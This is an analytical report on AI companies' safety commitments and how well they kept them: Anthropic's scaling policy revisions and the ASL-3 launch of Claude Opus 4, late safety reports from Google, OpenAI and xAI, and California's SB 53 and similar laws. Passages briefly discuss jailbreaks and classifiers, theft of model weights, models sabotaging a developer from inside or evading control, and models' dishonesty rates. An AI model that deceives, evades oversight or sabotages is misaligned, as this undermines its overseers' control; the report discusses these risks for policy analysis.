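Anthropic made the wording looser or less specific in all four areas. In the new clause on methods, it requires tests on models without safety training and asks staff to consider attackers' own fine-tuning and tools, so that clause is not clearly weaker. The other three are weaker. Anthropic concluded that it needed more flexible policies and better tracking of its compliance. Six months probably allows better tests than three, and nobody could measure the sixfold margin with confidence. But a company that relaxes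 the requirements it misses will miss fewer of them without becoming any safer, so a good record under the later versions is weaker evidence of safety than it would have been under the first.

### How a model moves to ASL-3

The relevant threshold in May 2025 concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model reaches it if it could significantly help people with a basic scientific education, such as an undergraduate degree, make or obtain such weapons and use them. Anthropic assumes these people have funding and up to a year, and compares what they could achieve with full access to the model to what they could achieve with the online resources of 2023.

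Staff carry out a full assessment when a model's effective compute has grown fourfold since the last assessment, or after six months of improvements in fine-tuning and similar techniques. They present the evidence in a Capability Report, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the model is far enough below the threshold. If the evidence does not establish this, Anthropic must "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold". Anthropic must therefore strengthen its safeguards when it is unsure about a model, which is probably the best feature of version 2.0.

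For the weapons threshold, Anthropic must meet two standards:

- The *security standard* requires it to be "highly protected" against most attempts to steal the model's weights, including by criminal hackers, terrorists, corporate spies and employees. It does not cover states that specifically target Anthropic, or about ten non-state groups with comparable resources.
- The *deployment standard* requires it to withstand persistent attempts to misuse the model. Staff must build several layers of defense, fix new jailbreaks quickly and show through expert testing that attackers are "highly unlikely" to get consistent help. Anthropic set no pass mark for this testing, whereas in 2023 it had expected at least many dozens of hours of it per topic.

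Staff document the protections in a Safeguards Report, and the same two officials decide whether those protections meet the standards. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust see the decision and the report before a release, but the policy gives neither a veto. The duty to upgrade is a binding rule, while the two officials hold the decision rights over whether a model needs the upgrade and whether its safeguards are good enough.

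If the safeguards are late, the two officials may approve interim measures that give the same assurance, such as blocking some answers or moving the weights to an isolated network. If no such measures are possible, Anthropic must withdraw the model or, when the problem is security, delete its weights. It must also pause the training of any model at least as capable until it meets the security standard. Anthropic expected that it would rarely need to withdraw a model or delete its weights.

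### The launch of Claude Opus 4

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on May 22, 2025, as its first model with ASL-3 safeguards. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says Anthropic could not rule out that the model needed these safeguards, because it had done clearly better than Claude Sonnet 3.7 on some weapons-related tests. Anthropic had not found that the model crossed the weapons threshold. Some outside testers reported that Opus 4 performed "qualitatively differently" from any model they had tested. Claude Sonnet 4, released the same day, had improved less and did not approach the threshold.

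In Perrigo's TIME article *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, described the company's trials of how much Opus 4, without safeguards, could help a novice trying to make a biological weapon. Biosecurity experts graded the results, and the model did significantly better than Google search or earlier models. "We at least feel it's close enough that we can't rule it out," Kaplan said.

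Under its policy, Anthropic could release a model only if it had shown that the model was far enough below the thresholds, or if the ASL-3 safeguards were in place. It was still evaluating Opus 4, so it could release the model that day only under ASL-3. The upgrade was therefore less voluntary than Anthropic made it sound when it called the step proactive and noted that its policy allowed a higher standard than it was sure a model needed. As far as outsiders can tell, Anthropic kept the rule. They could see some of the safeguards against misuse, but only insiders could check most of the security.

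The main protection against misuse is a set of classifiers, separate language models that scan users' requests and Claude's answers in real time and block dangerous ones. Anthropic trained them on artificial examples of prohibited, borderline and harmless conversations. They are meant to stop universal jailbreaks, which work reliably enough to get Claude's help with a long series of steps. At launch, the classifiers covered only biological weapons, although the threshold also includes chemical, radiological and nuclear ones. Anthropic said it was considering extending them.

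Slower monitoring systems look for jailbreaks that the classifiers miss, and a bounty program pays researchers to report them. By the launch, researchers in the program had found one universal jailbreak. Anthropic paid $25,000 for it and then fixed it. Vetted organizations could get exemptions for legitimate work.

Anthropic also added more than 100 security controls. Employees who need access to model weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and their access expires automatically. Another control limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Because the weights are very large files, a thief would need a long time to copy them out, which gives the security team a chance to notice the theft. Anthropic called this control preliminary. It also listed "reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" as work still to do.

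The total burden of these safeguards is difficult to estimate. Anthropic reported that the classifiers caused a "moderate" increase in computing costs, without giving a figure, and acknowledged that the classifiers would sometimes block legitimate requests. About 5.2 percent of its employees worked in security or related jobs, near the bottom of the 5 to 10 percent range it had expected the standard to require. Kaplan told Perrigo that "we really don't want to impact customers" and that the company was targeting only the most dangerous uses. Neither he nor Anthropic mentioned any delay to the launch.

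Anthropic followed its rule when the burden was manageable, having decided in advance to prepare the safeguards for its next top model. This is real evidence that an if-then commitment can change what a company does, but only weak evidence of what Anthropic would do if a rule stopped a launch. The protections have also lasted. GovAI notes that the 2026 rewrite of the policy commits Anthropic to at least ASL-3 protections at its chemical and biological thresholds, whatever its competitors do.

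### What became of the promise to define ASL-4

Before releasing a model under ASL-3, Anthropic also had to confirm that the model did not need ASL-4, and it did this for Opus 4. In 2023 it had promised to define ASL-4, including the tests for it, before training an ASL-3 model, but it had withdrawn part of that promise by the time it checked Opus 4. In version 2.0, Anthropic promised to define only the capability thresholds, and it had to assess a model against them before deployment instead of before training.

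Anthropic published version 2.1 on March 31, 2025. The new version added a threshold for models that could substantially help the weapons programs of moderately resourced states. It also split the AI research threshold in two, one for automating entry-level research and one for dramatically accelerating scaling. In the change log, Anthropic wrote that it had "decided not to maintain" the commitment to define the next level's tests in advance, because capability thresholds do not naturally come in levels. Instead, Anthropic would reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

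On the day of the launch, *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, an article in the journalist Garrison Lovely's newsletter Obsolete, reported that the company had dropped the promise. An Anthropic spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and objected to the suggestion that the company could change its commitments at any time, since the board has to approve changes. Lovely later added Anthropic's reply that the current policy did define capability thresholds for ASL-4.

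Both sides were partly right. Anthropic had defined the thresholds, as it had promised in 2023, so critics who claimed that it had not defined ASL-4 at all were mistaken on that point. But the policy did not contain the tests that Anthropic had also promised. The company's public list of updates described version 2.1 as "minor updates" and mentioned the new commitment but not the one it replaced. The replaced commitment appeared only in the change log and in a marked-up copy of the policy.

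Anthropic kept the part of the promise about capabilities, though perhaps later than the 2023 deadline allowed. Version 2.1 came out less than two months before Opus 4, when much of the model's training had probably already taken place. Anthropic rewrote the part about tests before that part applied.

The ASL-4 safeguards were also mostly undefined. Anthropic wrote that ASL-4 security would protect against theft by states and planned to give more information later. Under its own rules, it must describe the safeguards for each threshold before training or deploying a model that reaches that threshold. This rule is binding, but it allows Anthropic to wait much longer than the 2023 promise would have.

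### The insider amendment

Version 2.2 took effect on May 14, 2025, eight days before the launch. Its only substantive change was to a footnote specifying which insiders the ASL-3 security standard had to protect against.

| | Before May 14, 2025 | From May 14, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk that Anthropic must reduce | "most insider risk" | "basic insider risk" |
| Insiders outside the standard | "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" | "sophisticated or state-compromised insiders" |
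| Meaning of "sophisticated" | Not defined | Having ongoing access to systems that process model weights, or being able to request temporary access |

The word "sophisticated" is misleading here because the definition is about access, not skill. An employee with no particular skill at theft counts as sophisticated if he can request temporary access to those systems. The main text still lists employees among the attackers the standard covers, but the footnote now excludes those best placed to steal a model.

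Anthropic called this a "minor revision". It argued that the weapons threshold is mainly about many people using an unprotected model, which is more likely to result from a universal jailbreak than from theft, and that the few employees who might be able to steal the weights would add little to that risk. For models that automate AI research, it was mainly worried about the models sabotaging the company from inside, which does not require theft.

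Critics replied that the change might be large. Anthropic had not explained which systems "process model weights" or how many employees could get access to them, and those employees could include much of the technical staff. Critics also pointed out that criminals often break into a company by taking over an employee's account. The standard still covers organized cybercrime, but they doubted that Anthropic could be highly protected against it if employees with access were no longer covered. The requirement for a second person's approval partly addresses this concern, since a criminal with one stolen account would still need someone else to agree.

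Anthropic's argument about weapons has some merit, but it overlooks what happens after a theft. A single employee who stole the weights could sell or publish them, giving many other people an unprotected model. Anthropic itself warns in the activation report that stolen weights would give attackers the "persistent and unfettered access" that its threat model is about.

The argument about AI research is weaker. Since version 2.1, a model that can do an entry-level researcher's job has required only ASL-3 security and a written case that Anthropic has reduced the risks from misaligned models to acceptable levels. That security standard therefore has to protect every model up to the point where AI dramatically accelerates scaling. A less careful developer could use a stolen model to speed up its own research. Anthropic listed models whose weights would be "a massive boost to a malicious AI development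 program" in its early thoughts on ASL-4 in 2023, but it does not mention this danger in its explanation of the amendment.

### Whether Anthropic had met the old standard

The timing is a more serious concern, because Anthropic narrowed the security standard when it knew the standard would soon apply. After launching Claude Sonnet 3.7, it had decided to prepare ASL-3 protections for its next top model, and it was still finalizing them in early May. Critics suspected that its security fell short of the old wording, since it would otherwise have had little reason to hurry the change.

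If Anthropic had concluded before May 14 that it could not rule out Opus 4 having reached the weapons threshold, the old standard already applied to the model. In that case, Anthropic breached its policy if its protections against insiders were too weak for that standard and it had no adequate interim measures. But it may have met the old standard with temporary measures that were too burdensome to keep, or reached its conclusion only after the amendment. The activation report does not give the date of that conclusion, and Anthropic has not published an assessment of its security against the earlier wording.

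The public evidence best supports classifying the old insider clause as "rewritten before it applied", though outsiders cannot rule out a breach. Anthropic appears to have followed its own amendment procedure. It published the new text, a marked-up copy and its reasons, which allowed critics to find the change quickly. Anthropic did not mention competitors in its explanation, so the timing suggests that an approaching threshold prompted the change, rather than a rival's move.

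When Anthropic announced the safeguards, it said it would keep improving its defenses against "more sophisticated insider threats". The standard had included protection against many of these insiders until eight days earlier, but that protection was now an aspiration.

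## 2024 and 2025: promised safety reports and deadlines

Outsiders can easily check whether and when a company has published a document, though they could not check whether Anthropic's security met its earlier standard. The most familiar such document is the system card, or model card, in which a company reports how it tested a new model and what safeguards it added. In 2024 and 2025, critics accused OpenAI, Google and xAI of rushing their tests, publishing these cards late or not publishing them at all. Whether the companies broke a promise depends on exactly what they had promised and by when.

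### What the companies had promised

In July 2023, Google, OpenAI and other companies voluntarily promised the White House that they would publish a report on every major public release more powerful than the current state of the art. The reports would cover safety evaluations, the model's limitations and the results of adversarial testing. That October, Google also accepted a G7 code under which companies "publicly report" their systems' capabilities and limitations. Nolan and Kahn (2025) quote both promises in the Fortune article *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*. The Seoul pledge added a promise of transparency about risk assessments and outsiders' role in them.

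None of these promises set a deadline for the report. A company that publishes it three weeks after a launch has not broken its promise, although most readers would expect the report at launch.

The Seoul pledge set a date for publishing a safety framework, and xAI later set a date for the final version of its own. The promise to test a model before release also has a deadline, since testing must happen before the release, but it sets no minimum length for the testing.

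| Case | Promise and where it stood | Release or due date | What the company did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Test before release (OpenAI's framework, White House) | May 2024 | Tested in one week | Kept, as far as outsiders can tell |
| OpenAI's Deep Research | Publish a report (White House) | February 2025 | Published 22 days later | No clause breached |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Publish a report (White House, G7, Seoul) | March 25, 2025 | Published a short card on April 16 and details on April 28 | No clause breached |
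| GPT-4.1 | Publish a report if the model exceeds the state of the art (White House) | April 14, 2025 | Published no system card | Never triggered (doubtful) |
| Grok 4 | Be open about risk assessment (Seoul) | July 9, 2025 | Published a card dated August 20 | No clause breached |
| xAI's first framework | Publish by the French summit (Seoul) | February 2025 | Published a draft | Kept in part |
| xAI's final framework | "We plan to release" it within three months (xAI's draft) | May 10, 2025 | Published it on August 20 | Goal missed |
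| Mistral AI's framework | Publish by the French summit (Seoul) | February 2025 | Not on METR's list in December 2025 | Apparently breached |

### Shortened testing at OpenAI

GPT-4o was OpenAI's first big chance to apply its beta framework. In July 2024, the Washington Post reported that staff had squeezed the tests into one week to meet the launch date OpenAI's leaders had set. One person familiar with the matter said the company had planned the launch party "prior to knowing if it was safe to launch".

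A member of OpenAI's preparedness team confirmed that the tests took one week but said this was enough time to complete them. In April, he and company leaders had agreed that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The results could therefore have changed which version OpenAI launched, but probably not the launch date.

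The team warned the Safety Advisory Group that it would have little time to analyze the results. This did not breach the framework, which let leadership decide without the group.

OpenAI said that it "didn't cut corners" and had committed to giving the process more time in the future. It made that commitment only in a statement to the press and did not specify how much time. In April 2025, the Financial Times, citing eight people familiar with the matter, reported that testers had recently been given just days, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* contrasts the few days for o3 with six months for GPT-4.

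Shorter tests are not necessarily worse, and OpenAI was moving toward automated tests, which it required in the new framework it published four days after the Financial Times report. But people involved also said the testing was less thorough and short of resources, and automation does not excuse those problems.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the "experimental" label

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025, without a model card. On April 2, a spokesperson told Fortune that Google had tested the model before release and that a card was "forthcoming". The next day, Tulsee Doshi, Gemini's head of product, told TechCrunch that there was no card because the release was "experimental". She said such releases were limited and meant to collect feedback, and that Google would publish a card at the production launch. But the release was hardly limited. Google had already made the model available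 to all of its free users, who number in the hundreds of millions, as TIME pointed out that August.

The card came out 22 days after the release and had only a brief section on safety tests. On April 28, Google added a 17-page document describing specific evaluations, which found "significant" but not yet dangerous improvements in areas such as hacking. It published a longer report in late June.

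Google also changed what it promised. In the first version of its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), Google wrote that it would publish reports on dangerous capabilities "at regular cadences, including one coming soon". By the May 9 update, it had removed that sentence from the opening paragraph and wrote there instead that it may update its cards "from time-to-time", which commits it to very little.

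In *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, the campaign group PauseAI accused Google of breaking two Seoul commitments. PauseAI thought Google had violated the spirit of the first, which was to assess a model's risks before deploying it. This charge is weak because the commitment is about assessing risks, not publishing the results, and Google said it had done the tests in time.

The second was to explain how outsiders such as governments take part in assessing risks, and here PauseAI had a better case. In April, Google did not answer when Fortune asked whether the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, had examined Gemini 2.5 Pro. The April 28 update mentioned outside testers without naming them. In August, Google told TIME that it had shared the model with the institute only after releasing it, and that it had also shared it with outside experts including Apollo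 Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. Google gave this explanation very late, but it did not breach the clause because the Seoul pledge sets no deadline for it.

PauseAI called a protest for June 30, and on August 29 its UK branch published an open letter signed by 60 British lawmakers. The lawmakers asked Google to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, publish safety reports on a set timeline, and name the outside testers and the dates of their tests (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*). Google replied that it was fulfilling its commitments.

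The lawmakers had no law to enforce. One of the government's ministers had said in 2024 that he would "require" companies to share safety tests, but the government had since reportedly delayed its AI legislation.

Google changed its framework the following month. Version 3.0 requires a risk assessment for the first external deployment of each new frontier model, which would cover an "experimental" public release. The clause does not require Google to publish the assessment when it releases the model. There is no evidence that the letter prompted the change.

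### GPT-4.1 and the meaning of "frontier"

OpenAI launched GPT-4.1 on April 14, 2025, the day before it replaced its beta framework. It told TechCrunch that the model "is not a frontier model" and so would not get its own system card, according to *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025).

This explanation fits the White House commitment fairly well, since the commitment covered only models more powerful than the current state of the art. OpenAI argued that its reasoning models outperformed GPT-4.1 on many benchmarks. But GPT-4.1 beat some of OpenAI's existing models on other tests, particularly in programming, and the company decided for itself which comparison mattered. The commitment probably never applied to GPT-4.1, but a company could avoid many reports by reasoning this way.

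Without a card, outsiders also could not compare the model's risk scores with the beta framework's limit on releases. OpenAI later reported some safety results when it added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT. VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4.1 and 4.1 mini to ChatGPT* reports that the model scored 0.23 on an academic jailbreak test, behind o3 and GPT-4o-mini, but 0.96 on jailbreak prompts written by people. These scores measure how well the model resisted misuse, not how dangerous its abilities were.

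### xAI's late card and late framework

Elon Musk presented Grok 4 on July 9, 2025 (Axios, *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"*, 2025). A week later, Nolan (2025) reported in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* that there was still no system card. According to KnowTechie, xAI said it had tested for dangerous capabilities but released no results, and researchers at its competitors OpenAI and Anthropic criticized the omission.

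xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is dated August 20, six weeks after the launch. TIME wrote on August 29 that xAI had yet to release any safety report on the model, so the card may have gone online after its stated date, or TIME may have missed it.

The delay mattered because xAI had found that the web version of Grok 4 scored 71 percent on the text questions of a test about troubleshooting virology experiments, while human experts scored about 22 percent. xAI added filters to block help with biological and chemical weapons, but the card gives no date for them, so outsiders can't tell whether they were in place during the first six weeks.

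xAI had not signed the White House commitments, and the Seoul pledge set no time for reporting on a model. Its own draft framework covered only models not yet in development in February 2025, which may have excluded Grok 4.

The draft was xAI's answer to the Seoul deadline. xAI dated one copy February 10, 2025, and wrote that it planned to release an updated version "within three months", which meant by May 10. Another copy is dated February 20, which would move the deadline to May 20. Wiggers (2025) reported on May 13, in *xAI's promised safety report is MIA*, that xAI had missed the May 10 deadline, as the watchdog group The Midas Project had noticed. The updated framework came out on August 20, at least three months after either deadline. xAI does not appear to have explained the delay.

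"We plan to" expresses an intention, so xAI missed a goal but did not break a binding rule. The Seoul pledge was voluntary and no government enforced it, but its deadline was a definite promise. xAI only partly kept that promise, because its draft did not apply to any existing model.

Other signatories did worse. The Midas Project reported in February 2025 that most of the sixteen original signatories, including Mistral AI, Meta and xAI, had not fully kept their promise to publish a framework. Mistral and Samsung were still missing from METR's list of published frameworks ten months after the deadline. Unless they had published something METR did not count, theirs are the clearest breaches here, because the pledge specified both what signatories had to do and by when.

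Once xAI published its August framework, its models could be checked against a stated limit, a dishonesty rate of 50 percent on MASK. Grok 4's model card, dated the same day, reported a rate of 43 percent, so xAI had probably seen the result before it published the limit. A week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9 percent, according to Brittney Gallagher's essay for The Midas Project, *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. xAI argued that the limit did not apply to a coding model. Gallagher replied that a model acting on its own, as coding models often do, may pose a greater risk of loss of control.

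xAI had not clearly bound itself to its criteria, so releasing the model was not a clear breach. But outsiders could see the problem within days because the figure was exact.

### How much competition explains

The strongest evidence of pressure from competitors concerns o3. The sources are anonymous, but they were involved in the testing, and they told the Financial Times that OpenAI wanted to speed up releases to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI. The accounts of GPT-4o's testing describe pressure to meet a launch date but don't tie it to a particular competitor.

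The case that competition delayed Gemini 2.5 Pro's model card depends mostly on outside experts. Fortune reported that Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology saw "a race to the bottom on AI safety and transparency". Google itself said it wanted to get the model to more people "asap". But if Google had finished its tests before the release, as it claimed, publishing a summary would hardly have delayed the launch. Competition could explain why Google did not wait for the card, but the card taking another three weeks is better explained by Google treating its publication as a low priority.

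Haste is an even weaker explanation for GPT-4.1, because OpenAI decided not to publish a system card for it. xAI's framework was not tied to a launch, so haste doesn't explain its delay well either. The framework was still overdue when xAI released Grok 4.

Politics may also have reduced the consequences of delays. Nolan and Kahn note that the Trump administration had signaled a lighter approach to regulation and that Vice President JD Vance, at the Paris summit, had put "pro-growth AI policies" ahead of safety.

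### Practice by 2026

By 2026, companies were publishing safety reports faster, at least for the best-known models. OpenAI had published GPT-5's safety report on the day it released the model in August 2025. xAI, now called SpaceXAI, launched Grok 4.5 on July 8, 2026, according to Constellation Research's *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5* (2026), and dated its model card July 14. That six-day delay was much shorter than Grok 4's six weeks, though by then California law also applied to frontier developers.

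The contents improved less clearly. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) states that its main purpose is to describe what the model can do. It reports a score of 65.5 percent on the virology test and calls the model's knowledge of dangerous biology "sub-threshold", but its biology section gives no figure for the threshold. The card for the next model, Grok 4.6, is dated August 12. Five days later, SpaceXAI corrected the card's results on four tests, including those on self-harm and honesty.

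Google's main dispute in 2026 was about which releases need a new assessment. On February 12, it updated Gemini 3 Deep Think, a mode for difficult reasoning problems. The new version scored 84.6 percent on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-2, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for an evaluation when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance", and an increase of more than 50 points seems to meet that standard.

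When The Midas Project asked about new evaluations, Google first said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. It later added that it had run further safety tests before the launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own card, which led Gallagher to suspect that Deep Think had already been running on the new model. If Google did run the further tests, it may have followed its rule, but outsiders cannot check this because Google did not publish them with the update.

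## 2025 and 2026: laws that hold companies to their own frameworks

Until 2026, a company that broke its own safety framework risked little more than bad publicity. California's SB 53, which took effect that January, requires the largest developers to follow the frameworks they write and publish, and lets the state seek penalties when they don't. It sets no limit on how dangerous a model may be and never requires a company to stop training one.

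### What SB 53 requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, counting later fine-tuning. It requires a framework only from "large" developers, those that together with their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

Under section 22757.12 of California's Business and Professions Code, a large developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for managing catastrophic risks. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evade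 control, or, without meaningful human oversight, commit a cyberattack or a crime such as theft.

The framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects. Five concern the models: capability thresholds, safeguards, the review of both before release or extensive internal use, the security of unreleased weights, and risks from internal use, such as a model getting around oversight. The other five are technical standards, outside assessors, updates to the framework, responses to safety incidents, and internal governance.

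Several duties apply whatever a company writes in its framework:

- It must publish a report on each new frontier model no later than the release, with a summary of its risk assessments and their results. The voluntary promises of 2023 and 2024 had no such deadline.
- It must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of its assessments of risks from internal use, every three months unless it sets another reasonable schedule.
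- It must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger.
- It must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about its compliance with the framework. Statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt.
- It must not retaliate against safety staff who report violations to the attorney general.

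A company may change its framework at any time without approval or advance notice, but if the change is material, it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. It could therefore amend a rule, release a model that the old rule would have blocked, and explain the change almost a month later. The statute doesn't specify which version binds the company in the meantime. Anthropic's own policy sets a stricter deadline, requiring the company to publish a new version by the day it takes effect.

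Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which depend on the severity of the violation and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. That maximum is at most 0.2 percent of the yearly revenue of any company that needs a framework. An analysis for the California Legislature shows that late amendments cut the maximum from $10 million, added the good-faith exception and made the assessments of internal use confidential. An earlier draft required yearly outside audits of compliance, according to a committee analysis for the California State Assembly. The audits would have started in 2030, to give the young auditing industry time to grow.

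### What an attorney general could prove

OpenAI names its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, as its framework under SB 53. The document contains binding rules, decision rights and aspirations.

One binding rule requires OpenAI to run a set of automated tests on covered models before deployment. An attorney general could prove a breach by comparing the test records with the release date. The public might even notice a breach, since the report on the model has to summarize the assessments.

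The main clause on releases is a decision right. If the remaining risk is above acceptable levels, OpenAI does not deploy the model unless it adds measures that "sufficiently minimize risk". An expert witness who considered the safeguards poor would only show that experts disagree with OpenAI. The state would have a better case if internal messages showed that the people who approved the release had judged the risk unacceptable. OpenAI also writes that it documents a justification for accepting a model's risks, so the state could win on procedural grounds if OpenAI released a model without that document.

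OpenAI writes, as an aspiration, that it will continue to research nuclear and radiological risks. It sets no date or amount of work, so one researcher working part-time might be enough to comply. But if OpenAI closed the project and then told the public that the research was going well, the attorney general could prosecute that as a misleading statement, however loosely OpenAI had worded the original promise.

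### Does the law reward vague wording?

SB 53 gives companies a legal reason to word their frameworks vaguely. A company that promises never to release a model above a stated test score can be fined for releasing one, while a company that promises "appropriate safeguards" could release the same model with little legal risk.

Tyler Johnston, the founder of The Midas Project, said the law sets a low floor. According to him, a company need only "adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice", communicate honestly about it, and change it when necessary rather than violate it (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

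Defenders of the law can point out that it requires companies to cover certain subjects. A framework that left out internal use, for example, would not comply, and publishing a deficient framework is itself a violation. This discourages companies from skipping a subject but does less about vague wording, because a company has to describe how it "approaches" thresholds and could describe an approach based entirely on its own judgment. Nothing in the list requires a pause rule, so Amazon, whose 2025 framework had no condition for halting development, would not have to add one.

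A $1 million fine is probably too small to make a company with billions in revenue delete a rule it finds useful, although the embarrassment of losing the case might. The fine also gives the company little reason to obey an expensive rule.

Lawmakers had tried stricter approaches. *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, compares six state bills and finds that the strictest failed while those that matched industry practice became law. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. None of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York has that requirement.

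### The complaint over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public allegation that a company had violated SB 53 came less than six weeks after the law took effect. In early February 2026, OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. The *GPT-5.3-Codex* system card describes this as a precaution, because OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model reached the High threshold but could not rule it out.

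Version 2 of the Preparedness Framework requires safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use of a model rated High for cyber capability. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI broke the law by going ahead without them. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and argued that the safeguards were necessary only when high cyber capability came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. Its tests and its Safety Advisory Group had found no such autonomy in this model.

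The Midas Project replied that OpenAI could not be sure of this, because an earlier and weaker model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and was relying on proxies. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the criteria did not look ambiguous to him.

The Midas Project's reading is more natural, because the main requirement depends on the High cyber threshold and doesn't mention autonomy. OpenAI's reading would also weaken the clause. Long-range autonomy is only a research category in the Preparedness Framework and has no threshold of its own, so OpenAI would decide case by case whether the duty applied. That would make the clause a decision right, and the attorney general would find a breach much harder to prove.

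If the duty did apply and OpenAI used the model widely inside the company, it probably breached the duty. OpenAI publicly argued that the safeguards were unnecessary and did not claim to have them. Good faith would not necessarily excuse the breach, because the good-faith exception covers misleading statements but not failures to follow the framework. OpenAI also explained its interpretation of the framework in the system card instead of amending the framework. If a court considered that interpretation a material change to the rule, OpenAI would have had to publish a revised framework and a justification within 30 days.

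The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the law but would not confirm or deny an investigation. It does not appear to have brought a case by early December 2026.

### OpenAI separates its legal framework from its voluntary one

OpenAI published the Frontier Governance Framework on May 28, 2026, less than four months after the complaint. OpenAI wrote that the Preparedness Framework would continue to cover practices that "go beyond current legal requirements". The new document repeats some of the Preparedness Framework's clauses and omits others.

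| Clause in the Preparedness Framework | In the Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|
| Automated tests before release (binding rule) | Kept |
| High and Critical thresholds for biological, chemical and cyber risks | Kept almost word for word, as Tiers 2 and 3 |
| Release only if safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk (decision right) | Kept |
| Halt development at Critical (binding rule, with some doubt) | No explicit clause |
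| Misalignment safeguards before large-scale internal use of a High cyber model | No specific requirement |
| Fivefold faster progress as a sign of Critical self-improvement | Replaced by a general comparison with human experts |
| Competitor clause, with a duty to tell the public | Left out |
| Powers of leadership and the board over releases | A reference to the Preparedness Framework for details |

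The most demanding rule in the older document, the halt at Critical, has no clear equivalent in the document California enforces. OpenAI writes that it may approve a model for continued development when the remaining risk is acceptable. This implies it would otherwise withhold approval, but the company sets no point at which it must stop.

The clause behind the GPT-5.3-Codex complaint is missing too. If OpenAI released a similar model today, The Midas Project could still accuse it of breaking the Preparedness Framework, but its claim that OpenAI had broken California law would be much weaker. There is no evidence that OpenAI left the clause out because of the complaint.

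The new framework is broader in some ways. It covers harmful manipulation, although OpenAI had removed persuasion from the Preparedness Framework a year earlier, and it again lists nuclear and radiological risks. It also uses the law's lower threshold for severe harm, more than 50 deaths instead of thousands. But OpenAI gives little detail on the added risks. It calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and defines no capability tiers for it, and the tiers for weapons describe only biological and chemical threats.

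OpenAI's legal department oversees amendments. The company presents material changes to the Safety and Security Committee of its foundation's board and to the board of its Irish subsidiary "for oversight", but neither has to approve them. It promises to publish its reasons within 30 days, the longest delay the law allows.

There is a reasonable case for having two documents. If every voluntary rule became a legal duty, lawyers might insist on deleting the strictest ones, perhaps including the halt clause. Separate documents let a company experiment with rules that the law doesn't require, but the state can then enforce only the weaker document as a framework.

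SB 53 still has some force over the voluntary document, because it also bans misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk, wherever they appear. A broken promise is not automatically a false statement, so the attorney general would probably have to show that OpenAI never meant to keep it or had misdescribed its current practice. He could also argue that parts of the Preparedness Framework belong to the legal framework, because OpenAI writes that the two "together describe" its practices, but no court has decided this.

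Anthropic had made a similar split in December 2025, when it published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and kept the Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. A late Risk Report would therefore breach Anthropic's policy but perhaps not California law. xAI, by contrast, adapted its existing framework.

### New York, Illinois and the European Union

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 | EU AI Act |
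|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framework duty applies from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 | August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 |
| Required description | How the company "approaches" ten subjects | "In detail", how it "handles" them | How it "approaches" them | Set out in a code of practice |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | Depends on severity |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | From 2028 | No |
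| Enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general, with a new state office | Attorney general | European Commission |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide sales, whichever is higher |

New York's law, as amended by the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), copies much of SB 53. But its requirement to explain "in detail" how a company "handles" each subject gives an attorney general a better argument against a framework of generalities. A new office in the state's financial regulator can also write rules, including ones that require more reporting, without new legislation.

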